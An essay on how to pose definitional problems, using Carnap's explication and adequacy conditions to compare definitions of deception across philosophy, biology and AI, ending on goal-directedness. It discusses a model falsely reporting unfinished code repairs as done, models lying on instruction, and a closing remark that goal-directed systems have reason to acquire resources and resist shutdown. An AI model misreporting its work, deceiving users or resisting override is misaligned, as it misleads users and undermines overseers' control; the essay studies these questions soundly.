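# Adequacy conditions for definitions: how to pose problems such as defining deception or goal-directedness

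## What does it mean to set the search for a definition as a problem?

A definitional problem is a research problem whose answer is a definition. It starts from a concept that people already use but have never made precise, such as deception, and the task is to decide exactly what the concept should cover. One way to pose such a problem is to write down adequacy conditions, the requirements an acceptable answer must satisfy, before anyone knows the answer. Philosophers and mathematicians have worked with such conditions for most of a century. AI safety researchers now have reason to use them too, because their field relies on several concepts that nobody has defined precisely, and because many of them hope to hand much of the research to AI agents, which need some standard for telling a good answer from a bad one.

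Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model deceived a user. The user asked the model to repair a program. The model left part of the repair undone but reported that it had finished, and the user believed the report. This case is invented, but the behaviour is fairly common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that stop early, claim to have finished when they clearly have not, and fail to mention problems. Suppose also that the model does this regularly, that its false reports win it approval it would not otherwise get, and that the laboratory finds no sign that the model believed the work was unfinished.

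*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, so a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's behaviour in ways that benefit the signaller. If approval counts as a benefit, the model deceived the user. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. By that standard, the model did not deceive the user.

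Collecting more logs will not help the laboratory choose a definition. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that composes a statement by flipping two coins. The first coin decides whether the system will or will not trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is a plan to trade without admitting it. Under a definition based only on the outcome, the system is deceptive in those cases, but under one that requires an intent to mislead, it never is, because the second flip doesn't depend on the first. A million more flips would give a very precise estimate of the frequency but would not resolve the disagreement between the definitions.

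### Reporting, stipulating, replacing

It is unclear what the laboratory wants when it asks what "deceive" means. It could want a report of how people use the word. Philosophers call such a definition descriptive or reportive, and usage can prove it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a descriptive definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate as a definition of George Washington, because someone else could have held the office first. A definition that is supposed to hold for every possible system has to be intensionally adequate, so an invented case like the coin-flipping system can count against it even if nobody builds that system.

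The laboratory could also stipulate a definition, which means assigning a meaning to a word without claiming that it matches earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is the made-up word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can refute such a definition, though it can be more or less useful. The laboratory could announce that in its own documents "deceive" means "state a falsehood that the user believes". This would be clear and easy to apply, but a reader who learns from those documents that the model deceives users will still understand the word in its usual sense and be as alarmed as that sense warrants.

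The laboratory needs to replace the vague concept of deception with an exact one that can serve the same purpose. Describing ordinary usage is not quite enough, because that usage developed around people and may not settle whether a system is deceptive when its beliefs are in doubt. Freely stipulating a meaning loses the connection to whatever made deception worth worrying about. The standard account of how to replace a vague concept with an exact one comes from the philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap.

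### Carnap's explication

Carnap called this procedure explication and described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). It replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. One of Carnap's examples is the everyday concept *fish*, which biologists replaced with a concept Carnap labelled *piscis*, meaning roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The everyday concept remains in use outside biological theory, where the new one isn't needed.

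Before proposing a definition, the explicator has to say which use of the word is at issue, by examples and informal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, recounts how Carnap set out to explicate what scientists mean when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and eventually separated two senses. E confirms H in the first sense if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold, and in the second if E raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If E raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, then E confirms H only in the second sense. Two people could argue about whether E confirms H in this case when they differ only in which sense they are using. People who argue about whether something counts as deception may likewise be using "deceive" in different senses.

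Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum. It should be similar enough to the explicandum, the old concept, to replace it in most of the cases where people used it, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it figures in many general statements, either empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems. It should also be simple, but Carnap ranked simplicity last and used it mainly to choose between candidates that meet the other requirements about equally well.

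*Piscis* does rather badly on similarity, because the everyday concept once applied to whales and the new one excludes them. Carnap accepted the loss because the narrower concept served biological research better. Temperature stays closer to its explicandum, since what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, but a metal rail feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Exactness also matters less than Carnap's list suggests. Brun (2016), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that *piscis* could be just as vague as *fish* and still be the better concept for biology. Brun therefore weakens the requirement so that the explicatum must only be no vaguer than the concept it replaces.

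The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject, because someone puzzled by an everyday concept gets a different concept and no answer. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a puzzle that disappears under a more exact concept was never a real problem. That seems too quick as a general answer. Asking how people in fact use a word is legitimate, and Brun concedes that explication is the wrong tool for that question. In other cases, Brun treats "changing the subject" as a fault to guard against case by case. Botanists have a concept of *berry* that excludes strawberries and includes bananas and aubergines, which suits botany but would be useless in a kitchen. So whoever wants an explicatum should say in advance which departures from ordinary use are acceptable, and for what purpose.

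### What a posed problem contains

Brun turns Carnap's remarks into a procedure and illustrates it with the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs's hardness scale. The explicandum is "x is harder than y", said of minerals. The purpose is an ordering that is robust, easy to use and helpful in identifying minerals. The definition must use mineralogical terms. The relation should be transitive (if x is harder than y and y than z, then x is harder than z) and asymmetric (if x is harder than y, y is not harder than x). Diamond should come out harder than most other minerals, and talc as not hard at all. If x is harder than y, x should scratch y. The resulting definition is that x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. It has a small defect, because some minerals resist scratching differently on different faces, but Brun judges that its wide scope and ease of use make up for this. The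 last condition nearly states the definition, so a person who can write conditions this good has already done most of the defining.

Deception is a harder case, and it shows why each part of the problem needs stating.

The *purpose* comes first, because it may remove the laboratory's dilemma. *AI Deception* adopts its definition so that researchers can detect deception empirically without assuming that models have mental states. Shkolnikov grants that a behavioural definition like this is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a model chose its output. A laboratory that wants to protect users from false beliefs has posed a different problem from one that wants to know what its model learned in training, so the two could reasonably adopt different definitions.

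The *vocabulary* is the set of terms that the answer may use. If a definition of deception may refer to what the model believes, much of the difficulty shifts to establishing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) counts a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. This works tolerably for people and animals. It is harder to apply to language models, because a change of context easily changes what they seem to believe, and because they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Whoever poses the problem can forbid the word "believes", or allow it and require the answer to include a test for belief. If they do neither, they may get a definition that looks finished but that nobody can apply.

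*General conditions* concern the structure of the concept and its relations to other concepts, like the transitivity of "harder". For deception, someone posing the problem might require that the definition specify who deceives whom and about what, or that it allow for deception without lying.

The problem should also include *test cases*, which can be required, excluded or open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which argues that researchers who study the inner workings of models need workable definitions of deception, gives two good examples. A feint in sport deceives an opponent although nobody says anything false, so a poser could make it a required case, which the definition must include. A person who misleads someone by accident causes a false belief without deceiving, so this could be an excluded case, which the definition must leave out. The definition may decide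 open cases either way, usually because informed people disagree about them or because usage doesn't settle them. The laboratory's coding model is probably an open case, since listing it as required or excluded would settle the contest between the two definitions without any argument.

The last part is a record of *known counterexamples* to earlier definitions. An old definition of "deceive" is to cause someone to believe what is false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that critics found this too broad because it includes inadvertent deception. Anyone who proposes a new definition should know both the old one and this counterexample. Brun regards studying earlier and rival attempts as the most useful practical strategy, partly because it can reveal that no definition satisfies all of the conditions.

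### Constraints and desiderata

Brun counts two conditions as absolute for every explication: the rules for the new concept must be unambiguous, and they must not lead to contradictions. Getting a particular case right can also be an absolute condition. An account of hardness that makes diamonds soft fails, whatever its other merits. Most of the remaining conditions are desiderata. They count in favour of a definition, but a proposer may give up some of one to get more of another, as Carnap did when he accepted a concept of fish that was more fruitful than the everyday one but excluded whales.

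It matters a good deal whether a condition is labelled strict or negotiable. Had someone posed the problem of defining *fish* with "whales are fish" as a strict constraint, a habit of speech would have ruled out *piscis*, a better concept. But if every verdict is negotiable, no proposal can fail, because its author can always claim some gain elsewhere. Brun doubts that anyone can weight the desiderata in a way that is both exact and non-arbitrary, and concludes that nobody can check a finished explicatum mechanically. Whoever poses the problem can still say which verdicts are firm and what might justify giving up the others. The laboratory might insist that accidental misleading is never deception, yet be willing to give up the verdict that a feint is deception in exchange for a definition it can measure.

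### Why a definition is a hard thing to ask of a research agent

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. On crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge. For example, most people can see whether a picture contains a bus, even though they can't specify what makes the answer right. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

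According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached the goal. "Define deception", on its own, is fuzzy in both ways. Stating the conditions a definition must meet helps most with clarifying the goal, and helps with checking only to a limited extent.

Set theorists wanted to define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as a set. Their one essential condition was that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. The usual definition takes the pair to be {{x}, {x, y}}, and a short proof shows that it meets the condition. Suppose {{x}, {x, y}} = {{u}, {u, v}}. If x = y, the left side is just {{x}}, so {u} and {u, v} both equal {x}, and all four objects are the same. If x and y differ, the left side contains one single-member set and one two-member set, so {x} = {u} and {x, y} = {u, v}, which gives x = u and y = v.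 The other direction is immediate. A research agent could produce this proof and a computer could check it. But {{y}, {x, y}} also meets the condition, so the proof does not single out one definition. It also does not show that the condition was the right one. The definition has odd side effects, such as x being a member of a member of the pair. Mathematicians accept it anyway because they already agreed that the condition captures everything they need from pairs, but there is no agreed condition of that kind for deception.

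The same difficulty arises in measurement. The paper on deceptive dialogue also proposes a measure of deception, belief misalignment, and reports that it correlates more strongly with human judgements of deception than four earlier metrics do. This is good evidence that the measure tracks what those judges call deception, but not that the judges were right. If they tend to mistake sincere error for deceit, a measure that agrees with them more closely will reproduce more of their mistakes.

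In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they check whether a number went up. In normal science, where Carlsmith includes mathematics, they rely on experiments and proofs. In conceptual research they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker. Searching for a definition as a posed problem involves both of the last two kinds of evaluation. An agent can prove that its definition is consistent and test it against the listed cases, but choosing the cases and conditions, and weighing the results at the end, is still conceptual work.

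That division matches what Africa (2026) expected in March 2026 in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*. Africa thought that AI could usefully generate twenty candidate formalisations of a concern for a researcher to evaluate, but that for the next eighteen months it would not replace the researcher's judgement about which one captures the concern. One of Africa's examples is defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, when a model feigns good behaviour while pursuing other aims) precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test examines the right thing. *Alignment is not solved* raises a similar worry, that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste may become the bottleneck in automating alignment research.

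A good definition may also not exist. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* suggests, with low confidence, that concepts like cooperation may have no crisp mathematical definition, and that a definition that suits one setting may not suit another. If deception is like that, the most useful answer an agent could return is an account of where each candidate definition fails, but a problem that accepts only a finished definition would exclude that answer.

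## What must a definition of deception satisfy?

Philosophers who write about deception between people usually start from the definition that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a survey by James Mahon, calls this the traditional definition. Because it requires intention, it excludes inadvertent deception, which the older dictionary definition includes. In one of the survey's examples, Steffi tells Paul about Friday's talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so by the dictionary definition she has unintentionally deceived him.

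A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but under the traditional definition, deception must result in a false belief. The definition doesn't require a statement, so someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. It doesn't require anything untrue either. In an old joke, Pavel truthfully tells the suspicious Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, Pavel has deceived him by telling the truth.

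Critics have objected to nearly every part of the traditional definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael did not deceive her, because he did not believe he was telling her something false. The philosopher Thomas Carson would count this as deception, because his definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. Other critics want the definition to include keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have given up.

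Some think the definition is also too broad. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, it seems odd to say that Andrew deceived him. If Andrew instead writes a book of bogus evidence for vampires and Ben believes it, that is plainly deception. So perhaps a deceiver has to cause the false belief by producing evidence for it.

Hiding information is harder to classify. Someone who removes a section of the newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake keeps the friend from forming a true belief but doesn't give them a false one. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 paper, counted this as deception, along with letting a child go on believing in Santa Claus. The usual reply is that ignorance is different from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga.

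Most of these disputes concern borderline cases, so someone posing the problem could list the newspaper and the bridge as unresolved without weakening it much. The dispute over intention is more serious because its resolution determines what kinds of thing can deceive.

### Three conditions

The standard example of deception without intention comes from fireflies. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and receptive females flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate that reply and eat the males that come down to mate. Biologists call this deception, though hardly anyone supposes that the predators intend the males to have false beliefs.

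In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) want a definition that covers fireflies as well as people. They set out three conditions, each with a different status, before comparing candidate definitions.

The *error condition* requires a definition to distinguish deception from mere mistake. Artiga and Paternotte treat this as a strict constraint and call it uncontroversial. That slightly overstates the agreement, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, who think people can deceive by mistake. But a definition that failed the condition would be of little use to anyone who wants to know whether a false statement was deception or a mistake.

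The *extensional condition* is a desideratum. Other things being equal, we should prefer a definition that covers the cases scientists and ordinary people already recognize as deception. Artiga and Paternotte defend this condition by appealing to charity. If a definition that rejected most of these cases were correct, the researchers who study deception would have to be deeply confused about their subject, which is unlikely.

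They also think the condition favours a single definition for intentional and unintentional deception. The condition doesn't require this, since two definitions, one for people and one for insects, could together get every agreed case right. Their best argument is that anyone with two definitions would often not know which to apply. For example, subordinate capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts dominant animals from food, and it is hard to tell whether the callers intend to mislead. This is a good practical reason for a single definition, though it doesn't show that there is a single phenomenon to define.

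The *harm-benefit condition* requires deception to benefit the deceiver and harm the deceived. Many biologists build some version of it into their definitions. Artiga and Paternotte agree that deception usually has these effects but deny that it must.

The error and extensional conditions together create a dilemma for definitions based on intention. A definition that requires an intention to mislead does badly on the extensional condition because it excludes the fireflies. But dropping the requirement without replacing it makes mere error count as deception, so Steffi becomes a deceiver again. Definitions in biology have mostly replaced intention with costs and benefits.

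### Misinformation and payoffs

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the most influential definition of this kind in *Signals* (2010). He used signalling games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each of them gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action. The amount of information that a signal m carries about a state q is

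I(m,q) = log2(P(q|m)/P(q))

The information a signal carries about a state is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. The probabilities are objective and conditional on what the receiver has observed, so a firefly can receive information without having beliefs. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.

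Suppose a male *Photinus* is flying over a patch of grass that contains a mate with probability 0.3, a predator with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.6. Mates and predators always answer his flash, and nothing else does. He therefore sees an answering flash with probability 0.4, and seeing one changes the probabilities as follows.

| State | Before the flash | After the flash | Ratio | Information |
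|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.32 bits |
| Predator | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.32 bits |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

If a predator sent the flash, it carried misinformation, because it raised the probability of a mate who isn't there. But an honest flash from a mate also carried misinformation, since it raised the probability of a predator who isn't there. The same is true of any signal that rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. Misinformation in this sense is very common, and most of it is harmless.

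Skyrms therefore added that the sender must send the misinformation systematically and benefit from it while the receiver is harmed. Artiga and Paternotte make these clauses precise by comparing what happens with what would happen if the receiver responded in the way that was best for itself in the actual state. Only the payoff clauses distinguish a mate's flash from a predator's. A male who knew that the flash came from a mate would still approach, so his ignorance does him no harm. A male who knew that it came from a predator would stay away, so his ignorance gives her a meal and gets him killed.

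The example also shows how the trick can last. If mating has a value of b to the male and being eaten has a value of −c, approaching a flash benefits him on average when 0.75b is greater than 0.25c, which means b is more than a third of c. Under that condition, he does better by approaching flashes than by ignoring them, even though a quarter of them come from predators.

In this example, a good deal depends on requiring harm to the receiver. Skyrms thought that not much depended on this requirement. According to *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019), he suggested calling cases without harm "weak deception". The honest female's flash would then be weakly deceptive, because she also flashes systematically and benefits when the male arrives.

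McWhirter, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, tries to improve the definition by considering the whole population of senders. He replaces misinformation with misuse, which occurs when one type of sender's signal shifts the probabilities differently from the average sender's. If every sender uses a vague signal in the same way, nobody misuses it. But Birch points out that a sender that conveys more information than average also counts as misusing the signal. McWhirter therefore needs the payoff clauses as much as Skyrms does.

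### Function instead of payoff

The payoff clauses in Skyrms's definition exclude many ordinary lies. Artiga and Paternotte cite a study by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy that sorts lies by who gains from them. A selfish lie that hurts its target fits the definition. A white lie doesn't, because it benefits the person who hears it, sometimes at the liar's expense, and neither does a spiteful lie that hurts both. Some of the study's participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else considerably.

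Harm to the target is also uncertain in some animal cases. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp led Nikkie to leave Yeroen alone, it seems to be deception. Nobody knows whether Nikkie lost anything by it, but we don't seem to need to know that to classify the limp as deception.

Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that harms itself by deceiving, so they used imaginary cases. In one, a few monkeys evolve the ability to spot an elusive predator, and they warn the group with an existing alarm call for a different danger. The group flees in a way that doesn't quite suit the new threat but is better than staying put, while the caller makes itself easier to find. This example gives weaker support than the human lies do, because the extensional condition concerns cases that science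 and common sense already recognise, and the imagined monkeys qualify only by analogy with white lies. A biologist who accepts a separate definition for animals could keep the payoff clauses.

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function rather than payoffs. On their account, a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in a target (or of keeping some information from the target) and it does leave the target misinformed. A thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Natural selection explains why evolved traits exist, and the speaker's intention explains why a human statement does, so *Photuris* flashes and Bill Clinton's denial of an affair can both have the function of misinforming.

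The account allows for error because a thing can have effects that are not its function. A capuchin that mistakes something harmless for a predator and gives the alarm misinforms its group. But alarm calls exist because they warned of real predators often enough, so misinforming is not their function, and the false alarm is a mistake rather than deception. The account can also explain why deception usually benefits the deceiver. False information tends to lead to worse decisions, and traits tend to acquire a function when they benefit their bearers, though the definition requires neither.

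Artiga and Paternotte accept that two flashes with exactly the same effects can differ in whether they deceive, because function depends on history. If a sudden mutation made some members of a population misuse a signal, Artiga and Paternotte would call this a collective error, because the misuse did not spread on account of its effects. They also argue that deceptive traits can last long enough to acquire a function even though their targets keep evolving defences, because recent selection is enough and a trait can be an adaptation without ever spreading to a whole population.

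### The problem of half-truths

The functional definition barely specifies what a "misinformative state" is. Artiga and Paternotte meant this as a virtue, since it makes the definition compatible with several theories of information. Birch argues that they have no good way to specify it. If the state has to be something like a false belief, the definition covers only animals with beliefs or similar representations. If misinformation is understood in Skyrms's sense, honest but ambiguous signals count as deceptive. An honest firefly's flash has the function of putting the male into a certain internal state, and that state raises the probability that a predator is present even when none is.

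One could answer that the honest flash has the function of causing a state that happens to be misinformative in Skyrms's sense, which is different from having the function of misinforming. Birch still has a point, because it is unclear which of these the definition requires.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis avoid the problem by requiring a deceptive signal to make the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The honest firefly's flash then doesn't count as deceptive, but the predator's may not count either. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distance between each probability and the truth (1 for the actual state, 0 for the others). When the flash comes from a predator in the example above, the score falls from 0.3² + 0.9² + 0.6² = 1.26 to 0.75² + 0.75² + 0² = 1.125. The male's probabilities have become slightly more accurate overall because the flash correctly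 ruled out an empty patch of grass.

Fallis and Lewis accept this result. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, they grant that the predator's flash seems deceptive but deny that it is. Fallis had made a similar argument in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), that such signals leave a receiver less well informed than it could have been but do not mislead it. In the example, the male's responses already account for the share of predators, and he still dies. The post asks whether a flash can still deceive him under those conditions.

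Excluding the firefly case is a serious drawback, since biologists regard cases like this as central. Birch also complains that accuracy measures often disagree, as a small change to the example shows. If the prior probabilities were 0.5 for a mate, 0.1 for a predator and 0.4 for neither, a predator's flash would raise the Brier score from 1.22 to about 1.39, so the male would be worse informed by that measure. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the actual state, which would rise from 0.1 to about 0.17, so by that rule he would be better informed. Whether the predator deceived him would therefore depend on the choice of rule and on how common mates are.

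Birch's own definition depends on why the receiver responds as it does. A signal sent in one state of the world is deceptive if it makes some *other* state more probable and elicits a behaviour that exists because it benefits receivers in that other state. The signal must also be part of a sender strategy that selection has maintained partly because of what the receiver's behaviour achieves. Male fireflies approach flashes because doing so has benefited them when the flashes came from mates, and predators exploit this. If receivers benefit from their response to an ambiguous signal in every state where senders use it, the signal does not exploit them.

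This definition doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Birch's example is the southern pied babbler. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food, so nestlings learn to associate the call with feeding. Shortly after the young leave the nest, adults also give the call just after an alarm, when they have no food, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. If Birch is right about this case, it is the real example of cooperative deception that Artiga and Paternotte could not find.

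Birch also understands the extensional condition differently. He gives little weight to ordinary intuitions about deception, since "altruism" already has a technical meaning in biology that departs from everyday use. But he wants a definition to cover biologists' core examples and to guide research productively. On this view, the harm-benefit condition is a problem because it would discourage biologists from looking for cases like the babblers, or lead them to describe such cases as something else. That seems a better argument against the condition than the invented monkeys, though it works only if such cases exist.

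### Deception as mimicry

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) concede that the earlier definition needed a better account of misinformation. They now say that a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing a *false representational state* in the receiver by being a partial copy of a model. A stick insect copies a branch, and a predator that looks at it represents a branch where there is none. A liar copies what an honest speaker would say. The model need not exist, so a liar can copy an honest sentence that nobody has ever uttered.

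The honest firefly no longer counts as deceptive, because the state that her flash causes in the male is true. Merely hiding the truth no longer counts as deception either. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste unpleasant and resemble each other, so a bird that sees one can't tell which it is, but the bird doesn't represent anything false. Similarly, the friend with the missing newspaper section would be ignorant but not deceived.

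Requiring a copy seems to help with Andrew and Ben as well. Brain surgery could have the function of producing a false belief, and the 2017 definition would apparently have counted it as deception, a problem raised in a footnote in the same paper. Surgery doesn't copy anything, so the new definition can exclude it. Pavel's double bluff is harder to handle. He tells the truth, so he isn't copying an honest speaker to create a falsehood. Perhaps he copies a liar who says "Pinsk" on the way to Minsk. But if it is this easy to find a model for him to copy, the copying requirement may exclude little.

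The larger drawback is that the definition now relies on a theory of what the receiver represents. If the male firefly's internal state means "mate here", the predator's flash makes it false. If it means "mate or predator here", the state is true and nobody has deceived him. Artiga and Paternotte say that an acceptable theory of content must rule out the second reading, and they point to several theories that might support the first. Skyrms had deliberately avoided attributing false content to signals. The new definition gets the cases right partly by requiring another theory to get them right first. Whoever poses the problem should decide whether to allow that.

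### People who do not intend to mislead

Krstić applies the functional approach to people in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2023) and argues that they too can deceive without intending to. In one example, women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of poisonous belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Large pupils can be a sign of sexual arousal, which may be why people found them attractive. The women knew that the drops worked but had no way of knowing why. On Krstić's account, the practice lasted because it misled people, so the women deceived their admirers much as *Photuris* deceives *Photinus*, whatever they intended.

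On this account, someone who sincerely gives the wrong location for a set of keys does not deceive, because sincere reports do not have the function of misleading. So the account can satisfy the error condition without mentioning intention. It does less well on the extensional condition, since many people would hesitate to say that the Venetian women deceived anyone. Krstić reduces this problem by distinguishing being *deceptive*, which depends on function, from being *deceitful*, which requires intent.

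That distinction is useful for the laboratory in the previous section, whose coding model reported unfinished repairs as finished. Under the functional account, the model was deceptive if training reinforced those reports because users or graders believed them, even if the model had no belief about whether the work was complete. If the reports were a by-product of something else that training rewarded, they were errors.

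### Definitions made for AI systems

Several philosophers have recently offered definitions specifically for AI. Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, discusses two of them. One is Christian Tarsney's (2025), on which a statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning with all the relevant available information and enough time to think. The definition needs no assumptions about the system's own beliefs or desires, because Tarsney thinks a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

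Leonard Dung (2025) defines the capacity for deception in a minimal sense. A system has this capacity if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs (or prevent true ones), and if it behaves that way because those false beliefs serve its goals. For Dung, a system has goals if attributing them to it helps to explain and predict what it does. The goals do not have to be internal states that control the system's behaviour.

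Thormann argues that both definitions fail the error condition, and begins with a human case. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday and tells John they should hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He makes fun of her, which she hates, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Mary has passed on her own mistake. But she has also moved John away from the belief he would hold if he knew the date, which satisfies Tarsney's definition. And she showed him the phone because his believing her would stop the mockery, which appears to satisfy Dung's.

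Dung's definition might avoid counting Mary as a deceiver if it required the *falsity* of the belief to serve the goal, since she would have been just as pleased if it really had been Tuesday. But this change would also exclude many liars. A car salesman who lies about new brakes wants the customer to believe the car has them, and would be just as happy if it did. The functional account excludes Mary more easily, because she shows John the phone in order to inform him.

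Thormann's second case involves a language model. Unicode, the standard set of computer characters, has no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums have claimed that it does. Suppose a model trained on those forums internally represents the claim as true. A user asks whether the emoji exists. The model says yes and, when the user asks for a source, links to one of the forum posts, which convinces her. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, and convincing them with sources helps achieve it, the answer satisfies both definitions. Thormann allows that the answer might be deceptive in some minimal sense but does not think it is strategically deceptive, because it matches the model's own representation of the facts.

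Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception. Dung can also reply to the case, because he already holds that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to whether it deceives than whether the false belief serves its goals. If the model's representation of the emoji is a belief, Dung can agree that the model made a mistake. If it isn't, the comparison with Mary is much weaker, because Mary's innocence depends on what she believed. The case is therefore a problem for Dung only if some states that fall short of belief can still determine whether a system is mistaken or deceptive.

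Thormann proposes such states and calls them g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for generalised). Together, they have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that a sufficiently different g-belief or g-desire would lead to different behaviour. A thermostat qualifies, in a very limited way, because it responds to different combinations of measured and target temperature. A table doesn't, because it can't remove one of its legs when someone wants it to be unstable. Function here again means the effect that explains why something exists. Thormann takes this idea partly from Artiga and Paternotte and applies it to the system's internal states.

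The resulting definition closely follows the traditional one. A system strategically deceives an agent about a claim when four things hold:

- its behaviour causes the agent to g-believe the claim, which is false (or keeps the agent from g-believing the truth);
- it g-believes that the claim is false;
- it g-desires that the agent g-believe the claim (or at least not g-believe the truth);
- it g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect, and these attitudes cause the behaviour in the way they function to.

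The seahorse model fails the second requirement, so its answer is an error. The definition also reproduces some of the old disputes. A system that talks someone onto a bridge without representing the bridge as safe or unsafe would not count as deceptive, just as Michael doesn't under the traditional definition. Hiding the truth counts as deception again. And Thormann concedes that the definition doesn't suit people, whose genuine beliefs and intentions matter more than the generalised kind. It is therefore not the single definition that Artiga and Paternotte wanted, though that may not matter to someone who needs a definition only for AI systems.

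Thormann is more careful than most about what the error condition requires. A weak reading requires only that deception and error be different concepts, so a definition passes if it classifies at least one error as not deceptive. The stronger reading, which Thormann adopts, requires it to do so for most paradigmatic errors. Tarsney's definition easily passes the weak test, since it does not count a false statement that tends to convince nobody as deceptive. Anyone who lists the error condition as a requirement needs to say which reading they mean, preferably with examples.

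Thormann also changes the extensional condition by taking the relevant usage to be that of AI researchers, who tend to describe strategic deception in terms of attempts, reasoning or intent. Thormann's definition follows them in excluding hallucinations, where a model produces falsehoods without trying to make anyone believe anything in particular. It also excludes trained reflexes, although researchers disagree about how to classify those.

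No one has yet shown that a language model meets all four requirements. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that track whether statements are true, but what would make such a pattern a belief is disputed. Thormann describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2024) on models that could lie on instruction. When lying, the models represented true statements in their final layers the way they otherwise represented false ones, and vice versa. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from honest answers, the models answered honestly. This suggests that separate states may carry the facts and the instruction to misstate them, but it doesn't show that a model represents what its listener will come to believe. Thormann proposes looking for such a representation at the end of a model's deceptive answers and checking whether disrupting it makes the model worse at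 deceiving. The laboratory could try this on its coding model. To apply the functional account, it would need to study how training had rewarded the false reports.

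## What must a definition of goal-directedness satisfy?

Dung's definition of deception applies only to systems that have goals, and many arguments about the dangers of AI also assume that the system has goals. Acquiring resources and stopping people from switching it off would help a system achieve almost any long-term goal, so a system with such a goal has a reason to do both. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses human override as a setback for such a system. It requires the system to be goal-directed, meaning that the system behaves almost as if it were maximising some objective, but does not require it to be conscious or malicious.

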